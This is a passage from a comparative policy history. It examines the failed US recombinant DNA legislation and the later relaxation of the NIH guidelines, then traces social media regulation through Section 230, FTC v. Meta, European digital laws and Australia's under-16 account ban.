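Specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to consider whether K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become dangerous. A doctor had cultured the original K-12 from a patient in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it colonised the human gut poorly. In July the chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, that the participants agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics. Many people overstated this finding, which did not settle whether K-12 might pass a plasmid to a hardier strain, or whether a laboratory worker might fall ill without infecting anyone else.

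That summer Cohen and a colleague, Shing Chang, reported that *E. coli* could do some of the splicing itself. They gave living bacteria fragments of mouse DNA already cut with EcoRI, and the cells joined the fragments to plasmids. Cohen argued that laboratory recombination therefore imitated a natural process, in which case bacteria had presumably been acquiring foreign genes for a very long time. But he and Chang had treated the cells chemically to make them take up DNA, and had selected the rare successes. The experiment showed that such recombination was possible, but gave little evidence of how often it happened in a gut or in soil.

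Both findings circulated in Washington before publication. By the end of 1977 some of the scientists behind the 1974 letter were writing that their fears had been exaggerated and that more than 250 studies had produced no sign of harm.

### Why no bill passed

Kennedy withdrew his support for S. 1217 in September 1977, citing the new evidence. A month later Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, had the bill set aside. Rogers and Harley Staggers of West Virginia tried again in February 1978 with a much simpler bill, H.R. 11192. It would have extended the NIH's safety rules to everyone for two years, with inspections and a fine of $5,000. Cities could have set stricter rules only if they were necessary to protect health or the environment. Fredrickson endorsed the bill and it got through committee, but neither it nor S. 1217 reached a floor vote.

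In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman blames the earlier failure on excessive detail. The 1977 bills stalled because they attracted so many amendments about procedure, even though nobody in the negotiations disputed the safety standards. Zimmerman was a House aide promoting the simpler bill, so he had reason to favor this explanation, but the simpler bill failed too. By mid-1978 the main dispute was over preemption. Chira reports that Senate aides thought the bill could not pass without a clause overriding local rules, and that Kennedy, who opposed such a clause, was losing interest.

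Kennedy and Adlai Stevenson of Illinois then asked the health department to use an old power over communicable disease to apply the guidelines to everyone. The department's lawyers doubted that the power extended that far. Congress adjourned, and a 1980 bill that would only have required privately funded laboratories to notify the government also failed.

The new evidence probably mattered most, because it removed the urgency that might have forced a compromise on preemption. Voluntary compliance also reduced the urgency, since legislators could assume that companies were already following the rules, and no accident had shown otherwise.

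### Commercial growth and weaker rules

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, that a living organism made in a laboratory could be patented. The organism was a bacterium designed to break down oil. Genentech sold shares to the public that October at $35 each, and the price briefly reached $88 on the first day.

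The NIH loosened its guidelines over the same years.

| Year | Evidence about risk | Money and lobbying | NIH guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Gut-bacteria specialists meet in August | Genentech founded; drug companies seek changes | Issued in June |
| 1977 | Falmouth meeting; Chang and Cohen's experiment | Scientific societies fight Kennedy's bill | Advisers discuss revision from May |
| 1978 | Workshop on viruses in January | Universities lobby for preemption | First major relaxation, December |
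| 1979 | Tests of a mouse tumour virus; NIH proposes a risk-assessment programme | Drug makers meet health officials | Further changes proposed |
| 1980 | | Chakrabarty ruling; Genentech's share sale | K-12 containment lowered, January |
| 1981–82 | | | K-12 work exempted, 1981; further revision, 1982 |

In 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, who had both attended Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary. In February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

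By then companies wanted to sell products and test organisms outdoors. In June 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and some microbes. Regulation was to depend more on a product's characteristics than on the technique used to make it. The framework gave companies binding rules without a new statute, though much later in development than Kennedy had intended. It also left the agencies to argue over jurisdiction, and by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend meetings of the committee meant to coordinate them.

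### Whether a window closed or a risk shrank

The historian Susan Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that governments, companies, scientists and other interested groups settled the issue by exerting influence, without resolving the technical problems. On this view, the hazards were still uncertain when the controls were lifted. Berg and other participants held that the risk had proved small. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health. In 1981, Congress's technology advisers had already judged the early fears largely unfounded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*.

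Decades of safety are good evidence that Berg was right about the risk, but they don't explain why officials relaxed the rules in 1978, when they could not know how the next decades would go. To separate the two explanations, a historian would want to know whether the evidence of safety came before the decisions, whether it persuaded people with nothing to gain, and whether officials relaxed the rules first where the evidence was strongest.

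The timing raises problems both for those who attribute the relaxation to evidence and for those who attribute it to commercial interest. The NIH's advisers began discussing a revision in May 1977, a month before Falmouth, and the agency proposed a programme to assess the risks only in April 1979, after the first major relaxation. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, complained to Chira in 1978 that the NIH was weakening its guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". But the advisers did have some evidence before Falmouth, because two British scientists had told the Asilomar meeting about experiments in which K-12 seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. The Chakrabarty ruling and Genentech's share sale cannot explain a relaxation that came eighteen months earlier, although the hope of profits might.

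Among those who changed their minds, the infectious-disease specialists at Falmouth are the best evidence for Berg's view, since many of them did no recombinant research. The scientists who signed letters to Congress are weaker evidence because they wanted to get on with their experiments. In Britain, the advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, the people most likely to be infected, and regulations of 1978 required companies as well as universities to report their work. British controls also became weaker after 1978, which Wright attributes largely to fear of losing business to other countries. Private records showing why the union members gave way would be more informative than the fact that they did.

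The order in which the NIH relaxed its rules fits Berg's account fairly well. It started with experiments using K-12, the organism scientists knew best, and continued to require case-by-case approval for cloning toxin genes and for releasing organisms outdoors, which some companies wanted to do. However, about 80 per cent of experiments used K-12, so pressure from researchers would have led to the same starting point. The relaxation of the rule on large volumes fits Wright's account better. The guidelines restricted cultures of more than 10 litres, which manufacturers needed. Companies objected, and in September 1980 the NIH's advisers handed the review of large facilities to local committees. Naumann reports that the advisers relied on industry's good record with ordinary fermentation, which was a reasonable analogy but not a test of recombinant organisms at that scale.

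Most likely, evidence made the first relaxation defensible, and scientific and commercial interests then helped extend it faster and further than the tests alone justified. Neither account shows that the governance window had closed by 1978. Extending the guidelines to a handful of companies that already followed them would have imposed little burden. But the policy window, in John Kingdon's sense, did close as legislators lost interest in a danger that seemed to be receding.

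### Europe's directives of 1990

The European Community adopted two laws on genetically modified organisms in April 1990, long after the NIH had exempted most laboratory work. One covered the contained use of modified microorganisms and required users, public or private, to assess the risk and notify the authorities. The other required official consent before anyone released a modified organism into the environment or put it on the market. Both laws applied because of the technique used, whereas American regulation depended mainly on the product.

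Some companies had reason to want a statute by then. In November 1989 a court in the German state of Hesse stopped the chemical company Hoechst from operating a plant built to make insulin with recombinant bacteria, because no law specifically authorised such facilities. Germany passed a genetic engineering law within months. Hoechst's case was an exception, since a company with an expensive factory usually has more to lose from regulation.

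The directives show that an industrial economy could still legislate fourteen years after the first guidelines, when the industry was larger and the laboratory evidence more reassuring. They are only partial evidence of what Congress might have done, because much of Europe's concern was about the release of modified crops and other organisms, which the Falmouth meeting had not addressed. Europe eased its rules for low-risk laboratory work in 1998 and tightened those for releases in 2001.

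### Asilomar after fifty years

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary of the 1975 conference. The programme included biological weapons, which the original organisers had kept off the agenda. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), published that month, opens with Berg's reluctance to say whether he regretted raising the alarm. Raising it seems to have done only modest harm. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines set research back by two or three years at most, and considers the caution prudent given what people knew.

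Other reassessments give the scientists less credit. According to an essay on governing artificial intelligence in *Issues in Science and Technology*, their self-policing was a small part of a longer process, and public negotiation in places such as Cambridge did more to earn trust. This is persuasive for Cambridge, where residents won inspections that the NIH did not require. It is less persuasive for the country as a whole, because most towns wrote no rules and the local boards built on safety standards that scientists had drafted.

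### Dating the signals and measuring the difficulty

Standard-setting appeared first, with the guidelines of June 1976. Drug companies were lobbying for changes by that November, and the lobbying became intense in the summer of 1977. Genentech already existed, but the clearest commercial signals came in 1980, too late to serve as a warning because the bills had died in 1978. Market concentration was never high in these years, as new companies kept entering. Infrastructure lock-in was slight until manufacturers built large fermentation plants in the 1980s.

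| Rule | Reach | Delay | Price | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Federally funded work; companies by choice | 16 months from Asilomar | New containment laboratories; two or three years' delay at most | Relaxed from 1978 |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Every laboratory in the city | Under eight months from the first hearing | A seven-month halt | Held |
| Kennedy and Rogers bills, 1977–78 | Would have covered all laboratories | Never passed | Licences or inspections; fines for violations | Never reached the floor |
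| Coordinated Framework, 1986 | Companies' products and outdoor tests | About 18 months from the first proposal | No compensation | Held, with later revisions |
| European directives, 1990 | Public and private users | Two years from the formal proposals | Assessments and notification; no compensation | Held; eased for laboratories, tightened for releases |

An observer in early 1977 who looked for concentration and sunk investment would have concluded that the window was wide open. That would have been right about the cost of regulating but a poor forecast of what Congress did, because low cost gives legislators no reason to act. Lobbying gave less than a year's warning that Kennedy's bill was in trouble, and some of that lobbying favoured a national law. Standard-setting worked differently here than in railways or television. The guidelines didn't lock anyone into particular equipment, but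 they gave companies a respectable standard to follow voluntarily, which made a statute easier to put off.

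## Social media, 1996–2026: early immunity and late laws

Congress passed the most important American law on social media in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. The law protects companies from lawsuits without otherwise regulating them. By the time legislators wanted to change the terms, some of the protected companies were among the largest in the world.

### Section 230

Two New York court rulings had made it legally riskier for an online service to moderate its message boards than to ignore them, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act dealt with that problem. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a state judge held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud, because Prodigy screened its message boards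 for offensive language.

Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, drafted section 230 to remove that penalty. It bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts, and a service does not lose this protection by removing material in good faith. Federal criminal law and copyright still apply. In 1997 a federal appeals court extended the immunity to a service that knew about a defamatory post and was slow to remove it, and other courts followed.

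Prodigy, with about two million subscribers, was small enough that a few large defamation awards could have ruined it. Facebook can afford good lawyers, but it depends on the immunity far more, because it carries billions of posts that no employee has read. Congress could repeal the immunity without compensating the companies, because they have no vested right to it. The obstacles are political. Democrats have mostly wanted platforms to remove more material, and Republicans have mostly wanted less removed. In December 2020 President Trump vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it did not repeal section 230, and Congress overrode the veto. The law also has defenders independent of Facebook, because small sites and non-profits such as Wikipedia rely on it.

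Facebook has offered to give up some of its legal immunity. In March 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that platforms should keep their immunity only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems and smaller competitors would have had to build them, so the proposal fits George Stigler's account of why industries ask for regulation.

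In 2018 Congress narrowed the immunity for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. The bill passed the House by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, after Facebook and the industry's main trade group had come to support it. Government auditors found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

### Facebook's growth, purchases and lobbying

Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. By the end of 2011, almost 850 million people used it every month, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, reports its lobbying costs to Congress.

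| Year | Monthly Facebook users at year-end | Federal lobbying | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 360 million | $0.2 million | |
| 2011 | 845 million | $1.4 million | Facebook restricts apps that link to competing networks |
| 2012 | 1.1 billion | $3.9 million | Facebook buys Instagram |
| 2014 | 1.4 billion | $9.3 million | Facebook buys WhatsApp |
| 2018 | 2.3 billion | $12.6 million | TikTok arrives in the United States |
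| 2020 | 2.8 billion | $19.7 million | Federal and state governments sue |
| 2024 | Over 3 billion | $24.4 million | Senate passes a child-safety bill |
| 2025 | Over 3 billion | $26.3 million | Meta wins the federal case at trial |

Meta's spending on lobbying rose almost sevenfold between 2011 and 2014. The totals cover every subject it lobbied on, including tax and, more recently, AI, so they don't show how much it spent on any one bill. They are also tiny for a company of its size. In 2024, Meta spent about 15 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of advertising revenue.

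In April 2012, Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, which was 18 months old and had 13 employees. Facebook had been developing its own photo app, which it dropped after the purchase. In February 2014, it agreed to pay $19 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp, which had more than 400 million users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, reviewed both purchases and let them proceed. The European Commission also cleared the WhatsApp deal, but in 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for misleading the Commission about whether Facebook could match users' accounts on the two services.

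Stopping either purchase would have caused little disruption while the companies were still separate, but the FTC would have had to predict that a photo app with no revenue would become a serious competitor. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

Friends and photographs kept users on Facebook more than physical infrastructure did. The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023) summarises a lawsuit in which 46 states argued that anyone who left would have to rebuild a list of friends and save years of posts again. Facebook also controlled the closest thing the industry had to a technical standard, the software interfaces that let other apps find a user's Facebook friends. From 2013 it denied these interfaces to apps that copied its main functions. When Twitter launched its video app Vine that year, Facebook cut off the interface that would have helped Vine's users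 find their friends.

### FTC v. Meta

The FTC changed its mind about the two purchases in December 2020. Its commissioners voted three to two to sue, and the FTC (2020) announced that it might ask the court to make Facebook sell both services. Because holding a monopoly is not illegal in the United States, the FTC had to prove that Facebook held monopoly power in some market and had kept it by buying its rivals rather than by competing well.

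The case depended on which market Meta was accused of monopolizing. The FTC said that Facebook and Instagram belonged to a market for "personal social networking", in which people share things with friends and family, and that their only competitors were Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. Meta replied that it competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had not supported its claim of a monopoly. He allowed an amended complaint to proceed in 2022 and held a six-week trial in the spring of 2025. He ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

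Boasberg found that Americans looked at friends' content for only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram. They spent much of the rest watching short videos by strangers, which an algorithm selected and which looked almost the same as TikTok's. He also examined what people did when an app became unavailable, as when India banned TikTok or Meta's services failed for several hours in 2021. He concluded that users treated the apps as substitutes.

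The FTC objected that such evidence can mislead. A monopolist may already have raised its price, or let its product get worse, to the point where customers will accept a poor alternative, so they appear to have plenty of choice. Economists call mistaking this for real competition the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about the wrapping material. Boasberg did not think the objection helped the FTC, because he found that the apps had improved and that users barely minded the growing number of advertisements. In one experiment, people who saw no advertisements spent only 7 per cent more time on Facebook. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favours strong enforcement, has since argued that he relied far too heavily on Meta's own experiments.

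Meta had about 30 per cent of the time people spent in the market if TikTok and YouTube are both included. Boasberg admitted that including YouTube was a closer call, and without it the FTC's expert put Meta's share at 54 per cent. American courts usually look for at least 65 to 75 per cent before they infer a monopoly. On the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a total of 1,800 points counts as highly concentrated. Meta alone would add about 900 points in the wider market and about 2,900 in the narrower one. An observer using concentration as a signal would have had to decide whether YouTube belonged in the market before knowing whether the signal was present.

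### How delay changed the answer

The statute the FTC used lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg held that the FTC therefore had to show that Meta had a monopoly in 2025, not just in the past. He accepted that it might once have made sense to treat social networking as a separate market. But TikTok had entered the United States in 2018, and by the start of 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it every month. His opinions in 2021 and 2022 had not mentioned TikTok.

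Meta might still have won an earlier trial. Counting TikTok but not YouTube, Meta's own expert estimated its 2022 share at about 58 per cent, which is also below the usual threshold. The delay probably hurt the FTC mainly because it would have been much easier to argue in 2018 than in 2025 that TikTok belonged in a different market.

The states had already lost their case because they sued too late. They filed on the same day as the FTC, and Facebook invoked laches, a doctrine that bars a claim when the plaintiff has waited too long and the wait has harmed the defendant. Boasberg dismissed the states' case in 2021. The appeals court agreed with him in April 2023, calling the suit "not only odd, but old". *Old, Not Odd*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, criticises the court for applying to states a rule meant for private plaintiffs. Laches does not normally bind the federal government,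 so the FTC could continue its case, but it could not pursue the restrictions on other apps, which Facebook had dropped by the end of 2018.

The FTC announced an appeal on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). In May it told the appeals court that Boasberg should have judged the market as it was in 2020. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia supported the FTC in the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), arguing that judging the market at the time of the verdict rewards defendants who drag out a case. Meta answered in August that friends' posts now make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC was still pursuing the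 appeal in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

Even if the FTC wins, the court might not separate the companies. The states that support the FTC accept that a court should choose the remedy based on conditions when the remedy hearing takes place, so TikTok would matter again then.

### Bills in Congress

In 2022 a bill to stop the largest platforms favouring their own products won a Senate committee vote of 16 to 6, and a national privacy bill won a House committee vote of 53 to 2. Neither bill reached the floor. The privacy bill was a late attempt to address the problem Bernstein had described in 2006.

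The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing their services to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation, and to give minors the strongest privacy settings by default. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, together with a children's privacy bill. A House committee approved an amended version that September, but House leaders never brought it to a floor vote, and it lapsed in January 2025.

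Meta and its trade group NetChoice opposed the bill, while Microsoft, Snap and X supported it. Civil liberties groups warned that companies would avoid lawsuits by removing lawful material, including some about gay and transgender teenagers, and some House Republicans feared that officials would use the law against conservative opinions. These objectors had no stake in Meta's profits, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025. A House draft that December dropped the duty of care and would have overridden state laws on the same subject. A similar dispute over preemption had helped stop the recombinant DNA bills.

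States passed their own laws in the meantime, and NetChoice persuaded judges to block several of them on First Amendment grounds. Federal courts struck down age-verification laws in Arkansas and Ohio in the spring of 2025. A legislature in 2005 would have faced the same constitutional objection, so this obstacle has little to do with Meta's size.

Congress could still act quickly on some subjects. In May 2025 it required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint. A year earlier it had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American service or face a ban. That law went from introduction to signature in less than two months, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. President Trump postponed enforcement several times, and in January 2026 a new company with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American business.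 Congress forced the sale even though more than half of American adults would have noticed if TikTok had disappeared. The case for the law rested on national security, and ByteDance had less political support in Washington than Meta.

### European duties and fines

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, kept a limited immunity for platforms, which are liable for unlawful material only if they know about it and fail to act. Unlike section 230, it also requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, publish an archive of their advertisements and give researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

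The European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, more than three years after the Act was adopted. It fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design also broke the law. The rules bind large existing companies, but enforcement has been slow and the first fine was far below the maximum.

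A companion law, the Digital Markets Act, is meant to change how the largest companies compete. It requires Meta, which still owns WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for the way it had asked users to choose between paying and accepting tracking. European users can now pay to use Facebook and Instagram without advertisements, but fewer than one in 10,000 have done so, according to evidence in the American trial.

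### Australia's minimum age

Australia's Parliament voted in November 2024 to bar under-16s from holding social media accounts, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025 and covered existing accounts as well as new ones. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, and courts can fine those that don't up to A$49.5 million. Children and their parents commit no offence if an under-16 has an account.

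The companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Those numbers exaggerate the effect, because one child may have several accounts and can open another. Surveys that ask families are more informative. In July 2026 eSafety, the Australian regulator, reported early results from a study following more than 4,000 children and their families:

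| Under-16s who | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| felt they were missing out without it | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Account-holding therefore fell by about a fifth and use by about a twentieth. Most children who had accounts before the law kept them or opened new ones, which they could do mainly because age checks were weak. Parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12 knew less than before about what their children were doing online. In a commercial survey described in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), only 31 per cent of children had ever encountered a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a study that found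 85 per cent of 12- to 15-year-olds still using social media after six months.

In March the regulator, eSafety, was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some cases by mid-year (eSafety, 2026), but the investigations were still under way in July. To win a fine, eSafety must show what steps each company could have taken, what they would have cost and which ones the company took. The communications minister, Anika Wells, accused the platforms of doing "the absolute bare minimum because they want these laws to fail" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*). In June the government proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million. The bill would also let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double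 Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*).

It is too early to call the law a failure, since the detailed figures cover its first three months and no court has yet tested the companies' excuses. But the law shows that a legislature can impose a rule on every large platform within about a year, and that getting the platforms to obey it may take much longer.

Other governments acted without waiting for the results. In January 2026, France's National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15. In February, Spain's prime minister announced plans for a minimum age of 16, and in March, Indonesia began restricting under-16s' accounts on services it considered high-risk. These countries are clearly moving toward age limits, though a vote in one chamber or a prime minister's speech is much weaker evidence than a law in force.

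### The American jury trials

Section 230 had long ended most lawsuits against platforms before a jury could hear them. Lawyers for families, school districts and states got around it by suing over design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and frequent notifications, and over what the companies had told the public. Judges allowed many of these claims to proceed because they did not depend on treating a platform as the publisher of a user's post.

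On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law by misleading people about children's safety on its services, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, said they would appeal.

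The New Mexico penalty was less than Meta earns from advertising in a day. The Los Angeles verdict may matter more, because thousands of similar claims were pending. If appeals courts accept the distinction between design and content, judges will have narrowed the immunity considerably without new legislation from Congress.

### Dating the signals and measuring the difficulty

Facebook's user base was enormous by the end of 2011. Concentration became visible when the company bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and by 2014 it was spending more than $9 million a year on lobbying. Standard-setting is harder to date because Facebook owned the important interfaces, but it began restricting other apps in 2011. All these signals appeared at least six years before the FTC sued in 2020.

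| Rule or case | Reach | Delay | Price | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-trafficking exception to section 230, 2018 | Existing platforms | Eight months | No compensation | Held; prosecutors rarely used it |
| FTC v. Meta, 2020 | Would have split an existing company | Eight years from the Instagram purchase to the suit, then five to a verdict | Separating services that Meta had combined | Lost at trial; under appeal |
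| Digital Services Act, 2022 | Existing platforms | Under two years from proposal to adoption | Compliance costs; fines up to 6% of turnover | In force; slow enforcement |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Would have covered existing platforms | House never voted | New design duties | Lapsed |
| TikTok law, 2024 | One existing company | Two months to pass, 21 more to a change of ownership | Forced sale; no public money | Upheld; enforcement postponed |
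| Australian minimum age, 2024 | Existing and new accounts | About a week in Parliament, a year to take effect | No compensation | In force; widespread evasion |
| Jury verdicts, 2026 | Meta and YouTube | Years of litigation | $381 million in the two cases | Companies said they would appeal |

Governments found it much easier to regulate what platforms may do than to change who owns them. For rules on access and liability, the signs that the window was closing were mostly false alarms, since Europe and Australia imposed such rules on the largest companies more than a decade after the signs appeared. These rules leave a company intact, and it can comply largely by changing its software. The FTC could have opposed Facebook's purchase of Instagram in the months between its announcement and its completion, but the purchase was itself the clearest sign of concentration, so regulators had almost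 no warning. TikTok is the exception on ownership, because Congress ordered its sale directly and did not have to prove a monopoly.

Congress enacted section 230 in 1996, when the industry was small and fragmented and had hardly begun to lobby, so none of the four signals could have warned of this obstacle.

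## How well the signals predicted difficulty in the historical cases

Governments rarely lost the ability to regulate a whole industry at once. Parliament never used its power to buy the railways cheaply, but it could still order every company to fit better brakes. When a governance window closes therefore depends on the rule. The table lists a rule for each of the five cases, with broadcasting and social media split in two, and dates each signal from roughly when an observer could have noticed it. The lead times exclude signals that came first but had little to do with the difficulty.

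| What became harder | Concentration | Lock-in | Standards | Lobbying | Harder from | Lead time | What stayed possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways: state control of profits | 1850s | 1836 | 1845 | 1836 | 1844 | 8 years | Safety and rate rules; nationalisation at a price |
| American railroads: federal rate control | 1893 | 1874 | 1886 | 1874 | 1897 | None | Safety equipment; rate control again from 1906 |
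| Radio: AM channels for non-profit stations | 1926–27 | 1928 | 1928 | 1923–28 | 1934 | 7–8 years | Splitting NBC; non-profit channels on new bands |
| Television: an incompatible colour system | 1926–27 | 1949–50 | 1941 | 1923–28 | 1951 | 2 years | Compatible colour; UHF tuners in new sets |
| Recombinant DNA: a federal statute | Absent | 1980s | 1976 | 1976 | 1977–78 | Under a year | City ordinances; rules under existing laws |
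| Social media: changing legal immunity | Absent | Absent | Absent | Slight | 1996 | None | Narrow exceptions; lawsuits over design |
| Social media: keeping Instagram separate from Facebook | 2012 | 2011 | 2011 | 2012–14 | 2012 | Months | Age limits and conduct rules; TikTok's forced sale |

The signals predicted difficulty poorly in three of the cases in the table. American railroads showed heavy investment and organised opposition 23 years before the Supreme Court's rulings of 1897, but those rulings depended on the wording of the 1887 Act, which none of the signals measures. Section 230 became an obstacle before any signal was clearly present. Congress lost interest in recombinant DNA when hardly any companies used it. The signals did better on British railways, AM radio and television. Facebook's purchase of Instagram left regulators only months to act.

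### How common the false alarms were

The railway and broadcasting cases include ten rules that bound existing companies, required no compensation from taxpayers and largely stayed in force. Two were British (rate control and the 1889 safety law), four were American railroad laws from 1893 to 1910, and four were American broadcasting decisions from 1927 to 1945. The affected industry was already lobbying before all ten and already concentrated before at least seven.

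Lobbying also came before Parliament weakened Gladstone's railway bill, before the Senate rejected reserved radio channels and before CBS's colour system failed. Because lobbying preceded both successes and failures, its presence alone does not help to tell them apart.

In a few of the ten, early warning signs may have prompted legislators to act in time. The Radio Act of 1927 made stations waive any claim to their frequencies. Congress had first imposed this condition in December 1926, within weeks of an Illinois ruling that pointed towards private ownership. If legislators were reacting to that ruling, they saw vested rights forming and stopped them. But most of the ten came long after the industry had matured, so they are hard to explain as quick responses to an early warning.

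### Whether concentration blocked rules

Concentration was the worst predictor of difficulty among the four signals. British railway shareholders defeated Morrison before the main wave of mergers. Congress passed its strongest railroad law when seven groups controlled most of the rail network, and NBC had to sell one of its radio networks when it and CBS dominated night-time broadcasting.

A concentrated industry might be easier to regulate. The FCC affected about half the country's commercial stations by changing the contracts of a few networks. In Bernstein's account of online tracking, by contrast, there were thousands of websites, and none could afford to stop tracking alone. Large companies may also fail to cooperate with each other in opposing regulation. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) cites research on British banking after the 2008 financial crisis, which found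 that the big banks stopped defending their common interests once they knew the government would force structural changes on them. Each then fought for terms that suited its own business.

Concentration most clearly helps regulators when they set rules about conduct. When a government wants to break up a company, concentration gives it a reason to act but also gives the company the money to resist for years. In the Meta case, the FTC also had to prove concentration, and the two sides could not agree on how to measure it.

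### What lock-in prevented

Lock-in blocked structural change more often than it blocked rules on safety or conduct. Parliament declined to buy the railways but regulated their brakes and freight rates. Europe and Australia imposed new obligations on Meta while the FTC was failing to break it up.

The distinction has exceptions. NBC sold a network and ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American business, and both are structural changes. Congress made railroads refit about a million freight cars, which was a safety rule but also a huge physical job. In all three cases, the assets stayed useful. NBC already ran its two networks separately, and the freight cars could still be used with new couplers. Sunk investment was a serious obstacle when a rule would have made equipment worthless or obliged the government to buy it.

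How long the equipment lasts also matters. Exempting existing television sets from the UHF tuner rule did far less damage than exempting existing railway lines, because television sets don't last as long. An observer would therefore need to know how much equipment a proposed rule would strand and how soon its owners would replace it anyway, and the total invested in an industry doesn't show either.

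### Whether standards bind only above some installed base

The two broadcasting decisions that made receivers obsolete had different outcomes. The FM move lasted when FM sets numbered little more than 1 per cent of homes with a radio, and CBS colour failed after nearly a quarter of homes had incompatible televisions. If there is a level of ownership above which a regulator can no longer make receivers obsolete, it lies between those figures. That range is too wide to be much use, and television ownership crossed most of it in about two years. RCA also took opposite positions on the two decisions, which may explain part of the difference.

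Below any such threshold, a standard often helped lawmakers, as the common railway gauge and the car builders' work on couplers did. The recombinant DNA guidelines, however, made a statute seem less urgent.

### What research on lobbying has found

Most stories about lobbying concern famous successes or scandals. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) tried to avoid that bias by collecting a representative sample of the issues Washington lobbyists work on. They drew organisations from federal disclosure reports, giving the most active a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for clinical social workers.

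The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. They sorted 2,221 advocates, about 40 per cent of them government officials, into 214 "sides", grouping those who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together.

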